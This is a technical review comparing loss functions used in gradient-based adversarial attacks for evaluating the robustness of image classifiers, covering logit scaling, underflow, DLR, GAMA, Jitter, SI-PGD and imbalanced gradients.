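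A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large after the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, according to Carlini and Wagner's longer paper of the same year. One of these attacks was Papernot's own, which picks pixels two at a time, sets them fully on or off, and stops after 112 pixels. When Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks, they took the gradients from the probabilities, where the inflated logits had made almost all the gradients close to zero.

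Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also changed the rule for scoring pixels and picked them one at a time. At T = 100, the attack then produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network. Still, the results give no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

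Carlini and Wagner are less convincing when they argue that larger logits worsened the flaws of the older attack in its original form, which took its gradients from the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pixel score by 10,000, so the ranking of the pixels does not change. If the original form also fails on distilled networks, something besides the scale of the logits must contribute. The repaired attack also differs from the old one in several ways, so its success rate alone does not show how much dividing the logits helped.

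### Dividing one model's logits

Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model that Matan Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. They then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, changing nothing else. Each run used 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic.

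In their larger comparison, the model classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy, six hand-set versions of PGD and APGD all left accuracy at 78.94%. Changing the step size has no effect when the gradient is zero, and the small drop from 81.30% probably comes from the five random starting points that each attack used. With the margin loss, the same attacks reduced accuracy to between 40% and 42.3%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they evidently did not rely on cross-entropy with the original logits, which would have made the model look almost twice as robust as it is.

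### A loss that sets its own scale

Dividing by a fixed number requires the evaluator to guess the number, and one number may not suit every image. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, proposed in 2023 to compute the scale afresh at every step. Their loss, called MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

MIFPE = cross-entropy of the logits (T/Δ) · z

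where Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits and T is a constant near 1. The attacker treats Δ as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the division only changes the scale. For a targeted attack, the loss is minus the cross-entropy of the target class on the same rescaled logits.

In the four-class example, Δ is 2, so with T = 1 the logits become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0) and the wrong classes have weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If someone multiplies the original logits by 100, Δ becomes 200 and the loss stays the same.

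Yu and Xu give two reasons why this should help. One is underflow, which they expect once the gap between the top two logits exceeds 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. In single precision, a gap of 16.64 already removes the correct class from the gradient, so the problem starts well below their threshold. They measured the gaps in three CIFAR-10 models and attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD. In the table, "lowest known" is the best result on RobustBench, from attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

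| Model | Gap between top two logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | up to about 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | mostly thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

For the model of Atzmon and colleagues, underflow explains the whole failure. Its gaps reach about 25,000, so even after division by 100 many of them would still be too large. The new loss and the margin loss avoid the problem equally well. A single gradient step was enough to show the difference: it left 79.83% of images correctly classified with the original loss and 49.76% with MIFPE. (The caption of that comparison names TRADES, but the figures fit this model.)

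The other two models have gaps far below any underflow threshold, but MIFPE still beats cross-entropy on them by 7.6 and 2.0 points. Yu and Xu attribute this to ordinary rounding errors. They computed the gradient of a two-class problem in half precision and found that its relative error was smallest when the rescaled gap T was near 1. When they attacked the TRADES model with T fixed at various values, the attack was also strongest near T = 1 and weaker at smaller and larger values.

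The match is suggestive, but another of their experiments counts against the explanation. They repeated the attack in half, single and double precision. Rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in double precision than in half, so if rounding weakened the attack, the weakness should have almost disappeared in double precision. But the results followed the same pattern in all three, except that underflow set in at different points. Yu and Xu conclude that extra precision is not worth the resources it takes. It seems more likely that rounding hardly matters until underflow sets in.

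A simpler explanation is that the weights on the wrong classes change with T at any precision. In the hypersphere model, the gaps between logits are so small that cross-entropy compares the correct class with roughly the plain average of the others. Cross-entropy does worst on this model, apart from the underflow case, and raising the scale should help most there.

The same explanation covers what Yu and Xu observed near the decision boundary, on images that MIFPE broke and cross-entropy did not. Under cross-entropy, the margin fell quickly towards zero and then stayed just above it, while under MIFPE it passed smoothly below. They attribute this to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. But as the margin shrinks, dividing by Δ also raises the scale. With logits of (3.1, 3, 1, 0), MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10 and gives the runner-up practically all the weight among the wrong classes,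 while cross-entropy gives it 84%. MIFPE therefore behaves like cross-entropy far from the boundary and more like the margin loss close to it, as long as the runner-up is clearly ahead of the other wrong classes.

Yu and Xu also argue that the margin loss is weaker than MIFPE because it uses only two logits. To test this, they set the scale so that underflow would remove all but a chosen number of logits from the gradient. The attack on the TRADES model grew stronger as they kept more logits. But keeping more logits requires a smaller scale, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

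### The theory of the best scale

Yu and Xu had earlier found T = 1 by trial. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues try to derive the best value of T for each image and step, and they call the resulting loss T-MIFPE.

Number the classes by rank, so that z₁ is the highest logit, and write a = t/Δ for the scale. For an untargeted attack on an image that the model still classifies correctly, Yu and colleagues rewrite the gradient as a sum over neighbouring ranks. The part that closes the margin is

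a(1 − p₁) · ∇(z₂ − z₁)

They assume that the computer adds an error of at most ε to this quantity, with ε equal to 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ or 2⁻⁵² for half, single and double precision. The relative error is then at most ε divided by the size of the quantity. The gradient ∇(z₂ − z₁) does not depend on t, so the bound is smallest where a(1 − p₁) is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

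with B = Σ exp(a(zⱼ − z₁)) and S = Σ (zⱼ − z₁) · exp(a(zⱼ − z₁)), both over all classes. B and S themselves depend on t, so this is an equation to solve numerically and not a formula to evaluate once. (Yu and colleagues describe the function behind it as linear in t, which overlooks this.)

With two classes, the quantity to maximise is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t = 1.28. In the four-class example, the peak is at about 1.08. The wrong classes then have weights of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, compared with 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 1. The theoretical value is therefore very close to the one found by trial.

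Yu and colleagues derive the best scale for each of the four situations an attack can be in. The underflow threshold, λ, is 103.28 in single precision.

| Situation | Quantity to maximise | Best t |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, model still right | a(1 − p₁) | ΔB(B − 1)/(−S) |
| Untargeted, model already wrong | a · p₁ | the larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₁ − z_y) |
| Targeted, target not yet on top | a(p₁ − p_target) | the larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₁ − z_target) |
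| Targeted, target already on top | a(1 − p₁) | ΔB(B − 1)/(−S) |

When the model is already wrong, or the target class does not yet have the largest logit, the quantity keeps growing with t, so only underflow sets a limit. If the attacker in the four-class example targets class 4, the formula gives t = 41.3, which means multiplying the logits by 20.7. At that scale the gradient is nearly ∇z₄ − ∇z₁, the direction of a targeted margin loss. It does not vanish, because the target's coefficient, 1 − p_target, stays close to 1 while the target's logit is far below the largest. Large logits therefore harm a targeted cross-entropy attack much less than an untargeted one, at least until the target has the largest logit.

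The theory's weak point is its assumption about errors. Yu and colleagues use one fixed error bound for numbers of every size, but floating-point errors shrink with the number being stored. A fixed bound suits 1 − p₁ when the computer calculates it by subtracting a p₁ close to 1 from 1, but it is a poor fit for the wrong classes' coefficients, which single precision stores accurately even at 10⁻³⁰.

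In the experiments, T-MIFPE was only slightly stronger than MIFPE. Across 30 models, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE did. That largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy fell from 47.24% to 47.05%, but AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 39.76%. On the two ImageNet models, robust accuracy was 0.02 and 0.08 points higher under T-MIFPE. Yu and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, so half of the table above is untested. The row for a model that is already wrong also cannot affect robust accuracy if the attacker keeps each adversarial example it finds.

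### Underflow inside the network

All these remedies act on the final logits, but some networks also contain softmax functions in earlier layers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of attention blocks. Each block scores every patch against every other patch, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for mixing information between patches. If one score is far above the rest, its weight rounds to 1 and the others to 0, and no gradient passes back through the scores, even with a margin loss at the output.

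Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, measured the gap between the two highest scores in a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The gaps reached about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. They then inserted a factor s into the attention formula:

softmax( s · QKᵀ/√d ) · V

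Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the block computes from the patches, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. Unlike a factor on the final logits, s changes the computation inside the model, and therefore the model's answers.

On a CIFAR-10 transformer with adversarial training, 100 steps of PGD left 61.10% of images correctly classified at s = 1 and 59.43% at s = 0.01. The same change in s lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.43% to 87.01%. Raising s to 10 weakened the attack, leaving 66.78% of images correctly classified, as expected from underflow. At s = 0.0001, the model still classified 86.23% of unaltered images correctly, which is puzzling because the scores should then be nearly equal, so that each patch simply averages over all the others.

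Different blocks may need different factors, so Jain and Dutta also search for them automatically with a method called Adaptive Attention Scaling. Before the attack, the method takes ten gradient steps on the factors, keeping each between 10⁻⁷ and 1, to make the rescaled model's internal features differ as much as possible from the original's. The ordinary attack then runs on the rescaled model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 58.01% with PGD on cross-entropy. With the margin loss, it fell from 59.98% to 57.73%, which confirms that changing the output loss had not solved the problem. Plain PGD did not lower accuracy as far, even when run for 1,000 steps.

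It is less clear which model's robustness these figures describe. Jain and Dutta list a separate accuracy on unaltered images for each rescaled model, which suggests that they also used the rescaled model to count the errors. The original model may correctly classify an image that the rescaled model misclassifies. The safe procedure is to use the rescaled model only to find candidate images and then test each one on the original.

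Their training experiments give firmer support because they also ran AutoAttack. For a transformer trained in the usual way against PGD, accuracy was 59.12% under PGD, 54.24% under PGD with attention scaling and 53.14% under AutoAttack. When they also rescaled the attention scores at intervals during training, the three figures were 58.12%, 57.78% and 56.61%. Compared with AutoAttack, plain PGD overstated robustness by about 6 points for the first model and 1.5 points for the second.

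## What do normalised margin losses divide by, and what does the division change?

A normalised margin loss divides the gap between two logits by another quantity computed from the logits, so that their scale no longer affects the attack. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides by a second gap, the softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and other losses divide by a single logit. The divisor changes as the attacker changes the image, so it adds terms to the gradient, and the attack moves in a different direction than it would with the plain margin loss.

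### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein define the DLR loss as

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with class 1 correct, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The top of the fraction is the margin and the bottom is positive, so the DLR loss has the same sign as the margin loss. On a correctly classified input it lies between −1 and 0.

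Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by a positive constant, does not change the DLR loss. Both operations preserve the order of the logits, so the formula uses the same classes. The added constant cancels within each gap, and the multiplier cancels in the ratio of the two gaps. The loss is therefore the same function of the image, and its gradient has the same direction and length.

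The proof also holds if a varies from image to image, and in that case the DLR loss has an advantage over the margin loss. Suppose a network multiplies its logits by a positive factor that depends on the image. An attacker can then raise the margin loss just by finding an image with a smaller factor. For example, shrinking the logits from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0) raises the margin loss from −2 to −0.2, but the DLR loss stays at −0.5.

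The divisor can't be the gap between the top two logits, because the loss would then be −1 on every correctly classified input. The third-highest logit is the first that works, so the DLR loss needs at least three classes. No other formula could do better with two. A loss of two logits that ignores shifts can depend only on their gap, and if it also ignores rescaling, only on the sign of that gap. It is then as flat as the error count. (The MIFPE loss of Yu and Xu escapes this problem because the attacker treats its divisor as a fixed number when computing the gradient.)

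### The gradient of the DLR loss

For a correctly classified input, number the classes by rank and write r = (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), which is minus the loss. The quotient rule gives

∇DLR = [ ∇z₂ − (1 − r)∇z₁ − r∇z₃ ] / (z₁ − z₃)

In the running example, r is 0.5 and the divisor is 4, so the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the four logits is (−0.125, 0.25, −0.125, 0), compared with (−1, 1, 0, 0) for the margin loss. Lowering the logit of class 3 therefore raises the DLR loss at the same rate as lowering the logit of the correct class. Lowering the class 3 logit from 1 to 0 raises the DLR loss from −0.5 to −0.4 but leaves the margin at 2.

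If the attacker held the divisor fixed, the gradient would be a quarter of the margin loss's gradient, and PGD with sign steps would move exactly as it does with the margin loss. Any difference between the two losses under sign-step PGD therefore comes from the divisor's gradient. APGD also compares loss values to decide when to halve its step, so the division affects that decision too.

The third class's share, r, is the margin divided by the sum of the margin and the gap between the second and third logits.

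| Logits | Margin | DLR loss | Share on class 1 | Share on class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (3.1, 3, 1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (5, 3, 2.9, 0) | 2 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| (5, 3, 3, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3.1, 3, 3, 0) | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Close to the decision boundary, the DLR loss behaves like the margin loss as long as the runner-up is well ahead of the third class. When the second and third largest logits tie, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is zero, and the loss is −1 however small the margin is.

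An attack can often break a tie between logits. In the three-class linear model of Robey and colleagues, the original input has the logits (1, 0, 0), so the two wrong classes start out tied. The first DLR step changes only the coordinate that separates these two classes, and later steps also lower the correct class's logit.

A gradient-based attack on the DLR loss can't make progress from a tie if the tied classes respond to the image in the same way. For example, suppose the model has a single input x and logits (0.95, x, −0.9x, −0.9x), and the attacker can move x anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1. From a random start at x = −0.5, following the gradient of the margin loss moves x to −1.1, where the logits of classes 3 and 4 reach 0.99 and the model errs. The DLR loss has zero gradient at the same start. It stays at −1 until classes 3 and 4 overtake class 1, then jumps to 1. Exact ties are artificial,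 but two similar classes with nearly equal logits and gradients could cause a similar problem.

### What the division gains and costs

On the 43 models that Croce and Hein trained or collected for their l-infinity comparison, accuracy under APGD averaged 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, the averages were 50.42% and 50.47%, so the division made almost no difference. The division helped the attack much more on some individual models, lowering accuracy by up to 21 points, and it never raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

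Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran APGD for 100 iterations on 19 CIFAR-10 models. The margin loss beat the DLR loss on 16 of them, by 0.05 to 1.10 points. But on a model by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, accuracy under attack was 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with the DLR loss. The division usually makes the attack slightly weaker, but on an unusual model it can prevent a large overestimate of robustness.

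The reason the margin loss failed on that model is less clear. Schwinn and colleagues point to the model's unusually small logits, which do weaken cross-entropy. But scaling all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change the sign steps of the margin loss. A scale factor that varies with the image could explain the failure, though they didn't test for one.

### The targeted form

For an attack aimed at class t, Croce and Hein use

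Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

With the old divisor, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target had the third-highest logit. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this but requires four classes, so standard AutoAttack does not suit datasets with only two or three classes. Shifting or rescaling the logits still leaves the loss unchanged, because a shift cancels in the new divisor and a scaling factor multiplies both the numerator and the divisor.

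The gradient is odder than the formula suggests. For the running example it is:

| Target | Loss | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | −0.444 | −0.123 | 0.222 | −0.049 | −0.049 |
| Class 3 | −0.889 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.123 | −0.099 |
| Class 4 | −1.111 | 0.025 | 0 | −0.123 | 0.099 |

An attack aimed at class 4 begins by pushing up the correct class's logit. This happens whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, because raising the top logit then increases the divisor by a larger proportion than the gap between the top logit and the target's. On a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, seven of AutoAttack's nine targets start below this average unless the third and fourth logits tie. The attack stops pushing up the correct class once the target's logit exceeds the average.

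Trying many targets seems to make up for this. Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack, run with nine targets, with five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack. Excluding MNIST, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.48 points, though it also had nearly twice as many runs.

### The softmax as a divisor

Taking the gap between probabilities instead of logits is another way to normalise it. If j is the runner-up class, then

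p_j − p_y = ( exp(z_j) − exp(z_y) ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

A shift multiplies every exponential by the same number and cancels. A rescaling does not cancel, because it raises every exponential to a power.

Write m for the probability margin, p_y − p_j. The gradient of a probability is ∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σ pₖ∇zₖ), with the sum over all classes. Substituting this gives the gradient of the loss −m:

p_j(1 + m)∇z_j − p_y(1 − m)∇z_y + m · Σ pₖ∇zₖ

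The last sum covers the wrong classes other than the runner-up. Their coefficients are all positive when the model classifies the input correctly, so the attack raises their logits, whereas an attack on the DLR loss lowers the logit of the third-ranked class. In the running example, the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.220, 0.204, 0.012, 0.004).

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) writes the same gradient as p_y times the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy plus p_j times the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy aimed at the runner-up. The paper concludes from this that the loss is more effective than the margin loss. The identity is correct, but establishing which loss is more effective requires experiments, which the paper also reports.

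The next table repeats the earlier test of scale. The weights are the shares of the wrong classes, and the last column gives the coefficient of the correct class's original logit.

| Scale a | Loss | Weights of classes 2, 3 and 4 | Coefficient of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.059 | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | −0.030 |
| 1 | −0.745 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | −0.220 |
| 10 | −1.000 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −4 × 10⁻⁸ |

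At a = 0.1, cross-entropy spreads its weight almost evenly, but the probability margin keeps 92% on the runner-up. The probabilities are nearly equal, so m is close to zero and the other classes get little weight. In the earlier example with two colour values, an attack using the probability margin at this scale therefore takes the same steps as one using the margin loss, while one using cross-entropy does not.

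Large logits remain a problem. At a = 10, the exact gradient has the same direction as the margin loss's gradient, but single precision rounds the correct class's coefficient to zero, as it does for cross-entropy.

This may explain why Carlini and Wagner reached only 44% of their targets using the gap between probabilities, while later attacks use it successfully. They attacked an ordinary, confident network, and models trained to resist attacks tend to be less confident. In Schwinn and colleagues' collection of models, the highest probability averaged 0.666, excluding two overconfident and two underconfident models.

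### GAMA

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, built their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, on the probability margin. It maximises

−m(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where p(x) and p(x′) are the lists of probabilities for the original and the altered image. The second term rewards any change in the probabilities. In a run of 100 steps on CIFAR-10, λ starts at 50 and falls in equal steps to zero over the first 25, so that the attack ends by maximising the plain probability margin.

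The gradient of the extra term is 2λ · Σ (pₖ(x′) − pₖ(x))∇pₖ(x′). It weights each class in proportion to how far that class's probability has already moved, so the term tends to keep the attack moving in its initial direction, much as momentum does. With λ at 50, a change of 0.01 in a class's probability gives that class a weight of 1, the same weight the margin part gives each of its two classes, so the extra term soon dominates the early steps.

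GAMA starts by randomly moving every colour value up or down by the full budget. Its step size begins at twice the budget and falls tenfold after 60 steps and again after 85. In the printed algorithm, the extra term measures change from this random start rather than from the original image, so it contributes nothing to the first step.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested the parts separately on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The figures are accuracies after a single run.

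| Attack | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| PGD, margin loss on logits | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| PGD, probability margin and extra term | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| GAMA with PGD steps | 53.29% | 54.95% |

With 100 steps, most of the gain comes from replacing cross-entropy. Using probabilities instead of logits adds 0.25 points, and the extra term adds 0.21. The full attack, which also starts from a corner, adds 0.44. With 10 steps, where λ stays constant, the extra term slightly weakens the attack.

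One NeurIPS reviewer of *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) thought the margin loss contributed much more than the extra term, and the table supports that view. Other reviewers said the paper lacked a theory of why the term should help.

On ten CIFAR-10 models, a single 100-step run of the full attack still left accuracy 0.88 to 3.10 points lower than APGD with the untargeted DLR loss did. It also beat FAB by 0.31 to 1.07 points in about a sixth of the time. The attacks differ in their starting points and step sizes as well as their losses, so the loss alone accounts for only part of these gaps.

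### Jitter

The Jitter loss of Schwinn and colleagues combines a division with random noise. The attacker divides all logits by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies by 10 and applies the softmax:

ẑ = softmax( 10 · z / ‖z‖∞ )

The loss is the Euclidean distance ‖ẑ + noise − Y‖, where Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The Gaussian noise is redrawn at every step and randomly changes how much each class counts, so the attack tries more classes than it otherwise would. Cross-entropy would not benefit from such noise on the wrong classes, because it uses only the correct class's probability.

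Adding a constant to every logit changes Jitter, although rescaling the logits does not. Jitter converts the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) to (10, 6, 2, 0), which have a margin of 4. Adding 95 to each original logit gives (100, 98, 96, 95), which Jitter converts to (10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.5), with a margin of 0.2. The attack then treats the model as far less certain, even though its answers and original probabilities are the same.

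Schwinn and colleagues added the parts of their attack one at a time against the Jin and Rinard model. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 52.34%. Accuracy fell to 18.29% when they divided the logits, to 18.13% when they also replaced cross-entropy with the distance, and to 7.54% when they added noise. The division therefore accounted for most of the drop, and the noise for most of the rest.

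Jitter left the lowest accuracy on all 19 models. Its lead over the DLR loss was 13.79 points on the Jin and Rinard model and between 0.03 and 3.44 points on the others. Jitter still led on every model when the DLR attack was given five restarts of 200 iterations. But Jitter had an advantage because Schwinn and colleagues chose its amount of noise for each model from five values, using 100 images, while the other losses had nothing to tune.

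Once an image fools the model, Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which makes the perturbations smaller. The attack keeps a new perturbation only if it also fools the model, so it loses no successes. The average Euclidean (L2) norm of the perturbations was 0.19 with Jitter, compared with 0.55 with the DLR loss.

### Dividing by the lengths of weights and features

A typical classifier's last layer computes each logit as Wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the list of features from the layer before, Wₖ is a list of weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. The product Wₖ · h equals the length of Wₖ times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, drop the constant, divide by both lengths and keep the cosine. Their attack, SI-PGD, maximises

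cross-entropy of the logits s · cos θₖ, with s = 15

Multiplying every logit by a constant scales the weights but doesn't change the angles, so the attack stays the same. Adding the same number to every bₖ has no effect either. But adding the same vector to every Wₖ changes the cosines, even though it also shifts all the logits equally.

The division also removes too much, because each class has its own weight length. Suppose the features have length 1 and the constants are zero. If class 1 has weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, and class 2 has weights of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the logits are 0.9 and 1.0. The model predicts class 2, but class 1 has the higher cosine. SI-PGD can therefore aim for an error that the model does not make, or miss one that it does make. Apart from Jitter's noise, the other normalised losses covered so far keep the order of the classes.

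Xu and colleagues ran 20-step attacks on seven CIFAR-10 models. SI-PGD left accuracy 0.18 to 1.18 points lower than the margin loss did and 1.88 to 3.30 points lower than the DLR loss did. The plain margin loss again beat the DLR loss, this time on every model. But their printed formulas for both losses use probabilities where the usual definitions use logits. If their code did the same, they compared SI-PGD with the probability margin and with a version of the DLR loss that depends on the scale of the logits.

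Training on the cosines can make SI-PGD less effective. Xu and colleagues also added a cosine term to TRADES training and tried several values of s. At s = 60, accuracy was 58.47% under SI-PGD, 52.20% under the margin loss and 49.06% under AutoAttack. Using SI-PGD alone would have overstated that model's robustness by more than 9 percentage points.

### Seven versions of one attack

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the cleanest comparison of divisors. It runs a targeted 20-step PGD attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and varies only the rescaling of the gap z_y − z_t. The last two columns compare each version with the unscaled gap.

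| Version | Misclassified images (of 10,000) | Found only by this version | Found only by the plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gap, no division | 5,219 | – | – |
| Gap between softmax probabilities | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Divided by z_y | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Divided by z_y + z_t | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Divided by highest minus lowest logit | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Gap between sigmoids of the two logits | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

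The third and fourth versions match in every column because both losses rise with the ratio z_t/z_y as long as the divisors are positive, so their gradients have the same signs and PGD takes the same steps. Rescaling the logits doesn't change either loss, but shifting them does. A negative divisor would reverse the attack's direction.

The sigmoid version depends on the values of both logits as well as the difference between them. The sigmoid curve is steepest at zero, so when the correct class has a logit of 5 and the runner-up has a logit of 3, a small change in the runner-up's logit affects the loss about seven times as much as the same change in the correct class's. Subtracting 5 from both logits leaves the margin at 2, but the correct class's logit then has more than twice as much effect as the runner-up's.

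The weak result for the targeted DLR loss is consistent with its gradient, which at first raises the correct class's logit when the target ranks low. Dividing by the full range of the logits avoids this problem because the range is never smaller than the gap in the numerator. This version did slightly better, but its loss is stuck at −1 when the target has the lowest logit.

Gao and colleagues suggest that an evaluator with enough computing time could combine several rescalings, since each finds images that the plain gap misses, but in their table no version adds more than 5 images in 10,000. The experiment also provides little evidence about the benefit of scale invariance, because it covers only one model, and that model's logits caused no problems for the plain gap.

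The final table compares the losses while the model still classifies the image correctly. The margin loss, the sigmoid version and the two ratios use only two classes, and every loss that includes a softmax uses all the classes.

| Loss | Formula | Unchanged by a shift? | Unchanged by rescaling? | Classes in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | Yes | No | All |
| Margin loss | z_j − z_y | Yes | Direction only | Correct, runner-up |
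| DLR | (z_j − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | Yes | Yes | Correct, runner-up, third |
| Targeted DLR | (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2) | Yes | Yes | Correct, target, third, fourth |
| Probability margin | p_j − p_y | Yes | No | All |
| GAMA | p_j − p_y + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² | Yes | No | All |
| Jitter | ‖softmax(10z/‖z‖∞) + noise − Y‖ | No | Yes | All |
| SI-PGD | Cross-entropy of 15 · cos θₖ | Only through the constants bₖ | Yes | All |
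| Ratio to correct logit | (z_t − z_y) / z_y | No | Yes | Correct, target |
| Ratio to sum | (z_t − z_y) / (z_y + z_t) | No | Yes | Correct, target |
| Ratio to range | (z_t − z_y) / (highest − lowest logit) | Yes | Yes | Correct, target, lowest |
| Sigmoid gap | sigmoid(z_t) − sigmoid(z_y) | No | No | Correct, target |

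## When does the margin loss itself point an attack the wrong way?

The margin loss can lead an attack away from an adversarial example even when the logits are well scaled. Its gradient gives the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest at the current image, but following that direction may not lead to an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget. The gradient of the correct class's logit may be so large that it outweighs the runner-up's, or the runner-up may be a class that the attacker cannot reach. Multiplying all the logits by a constant solves neither problem, because it doesn't change the relative size of the gradients or the order of the classes.

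### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, where j is the runner-up and y the correct class:

∇(z_j − z_y) = ∇z_j + ∇(−z_y)

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for cases where one term of the margin loss dominates the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction. They illustrate this with a model that has one input x and two classes. The input starts at 0, class 1 is correct, and the attacker may move x by up to 2 either way. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern. The logits change linearly between the columns.

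| x | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 (correct) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of class 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin loss | 0.5 | −3.25 | −3 | −2 |

At x = 0, moving right lowers the correct class's logit by 1 per unit and class 2's logit by 0.5 per unit. The margin loss therefore rises to the right, and a margin-loss attack ends at x = 2, where the model's prediction is still correct. The model makes errors only near x = −2. An attack that just raises class 2's logit moves left and finds them, even though the correct class's logit also rises on the way.

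The gradient at x = 0 is accurate, but the logits' slopes there are a poor guide to their slopes near −2. If both logits were straight lines over the whole range, the margin loss would be one too, and following it would lead to the best point. Imbalance therefore misleads the attack only where the model is nonlinear. Cross-entropy would not help here, because with two classes it rises and falls with the margin loss. Random starts do help in this example, because any start below −0.5 succeeds. Five of them would find an error about 90% of the time.

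### Measuring the imbalance

An image has thousands of colour values, and the two terms may conflict on some and agree on others. Ma and colleagues summarise the conflict in a gradient imbalance ratio. They compute each term's slope for every colour value and keep only the values where the two slopes have opposite signs. Among these, r₁ is the sum of the absolute combined slopes where the runner-up's slope is larger, and r₂ is the sum where the correct class's slope is larger. The ratio is r₁/r₂ or r₂/r₁, whichever is greater.

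| Colour value | Slope of z_j | Slope of −z_y | Combined slope | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −2 | r₂ |
| B | −1 | 5 | 4 | r₂ |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 | r₁ |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | neither |

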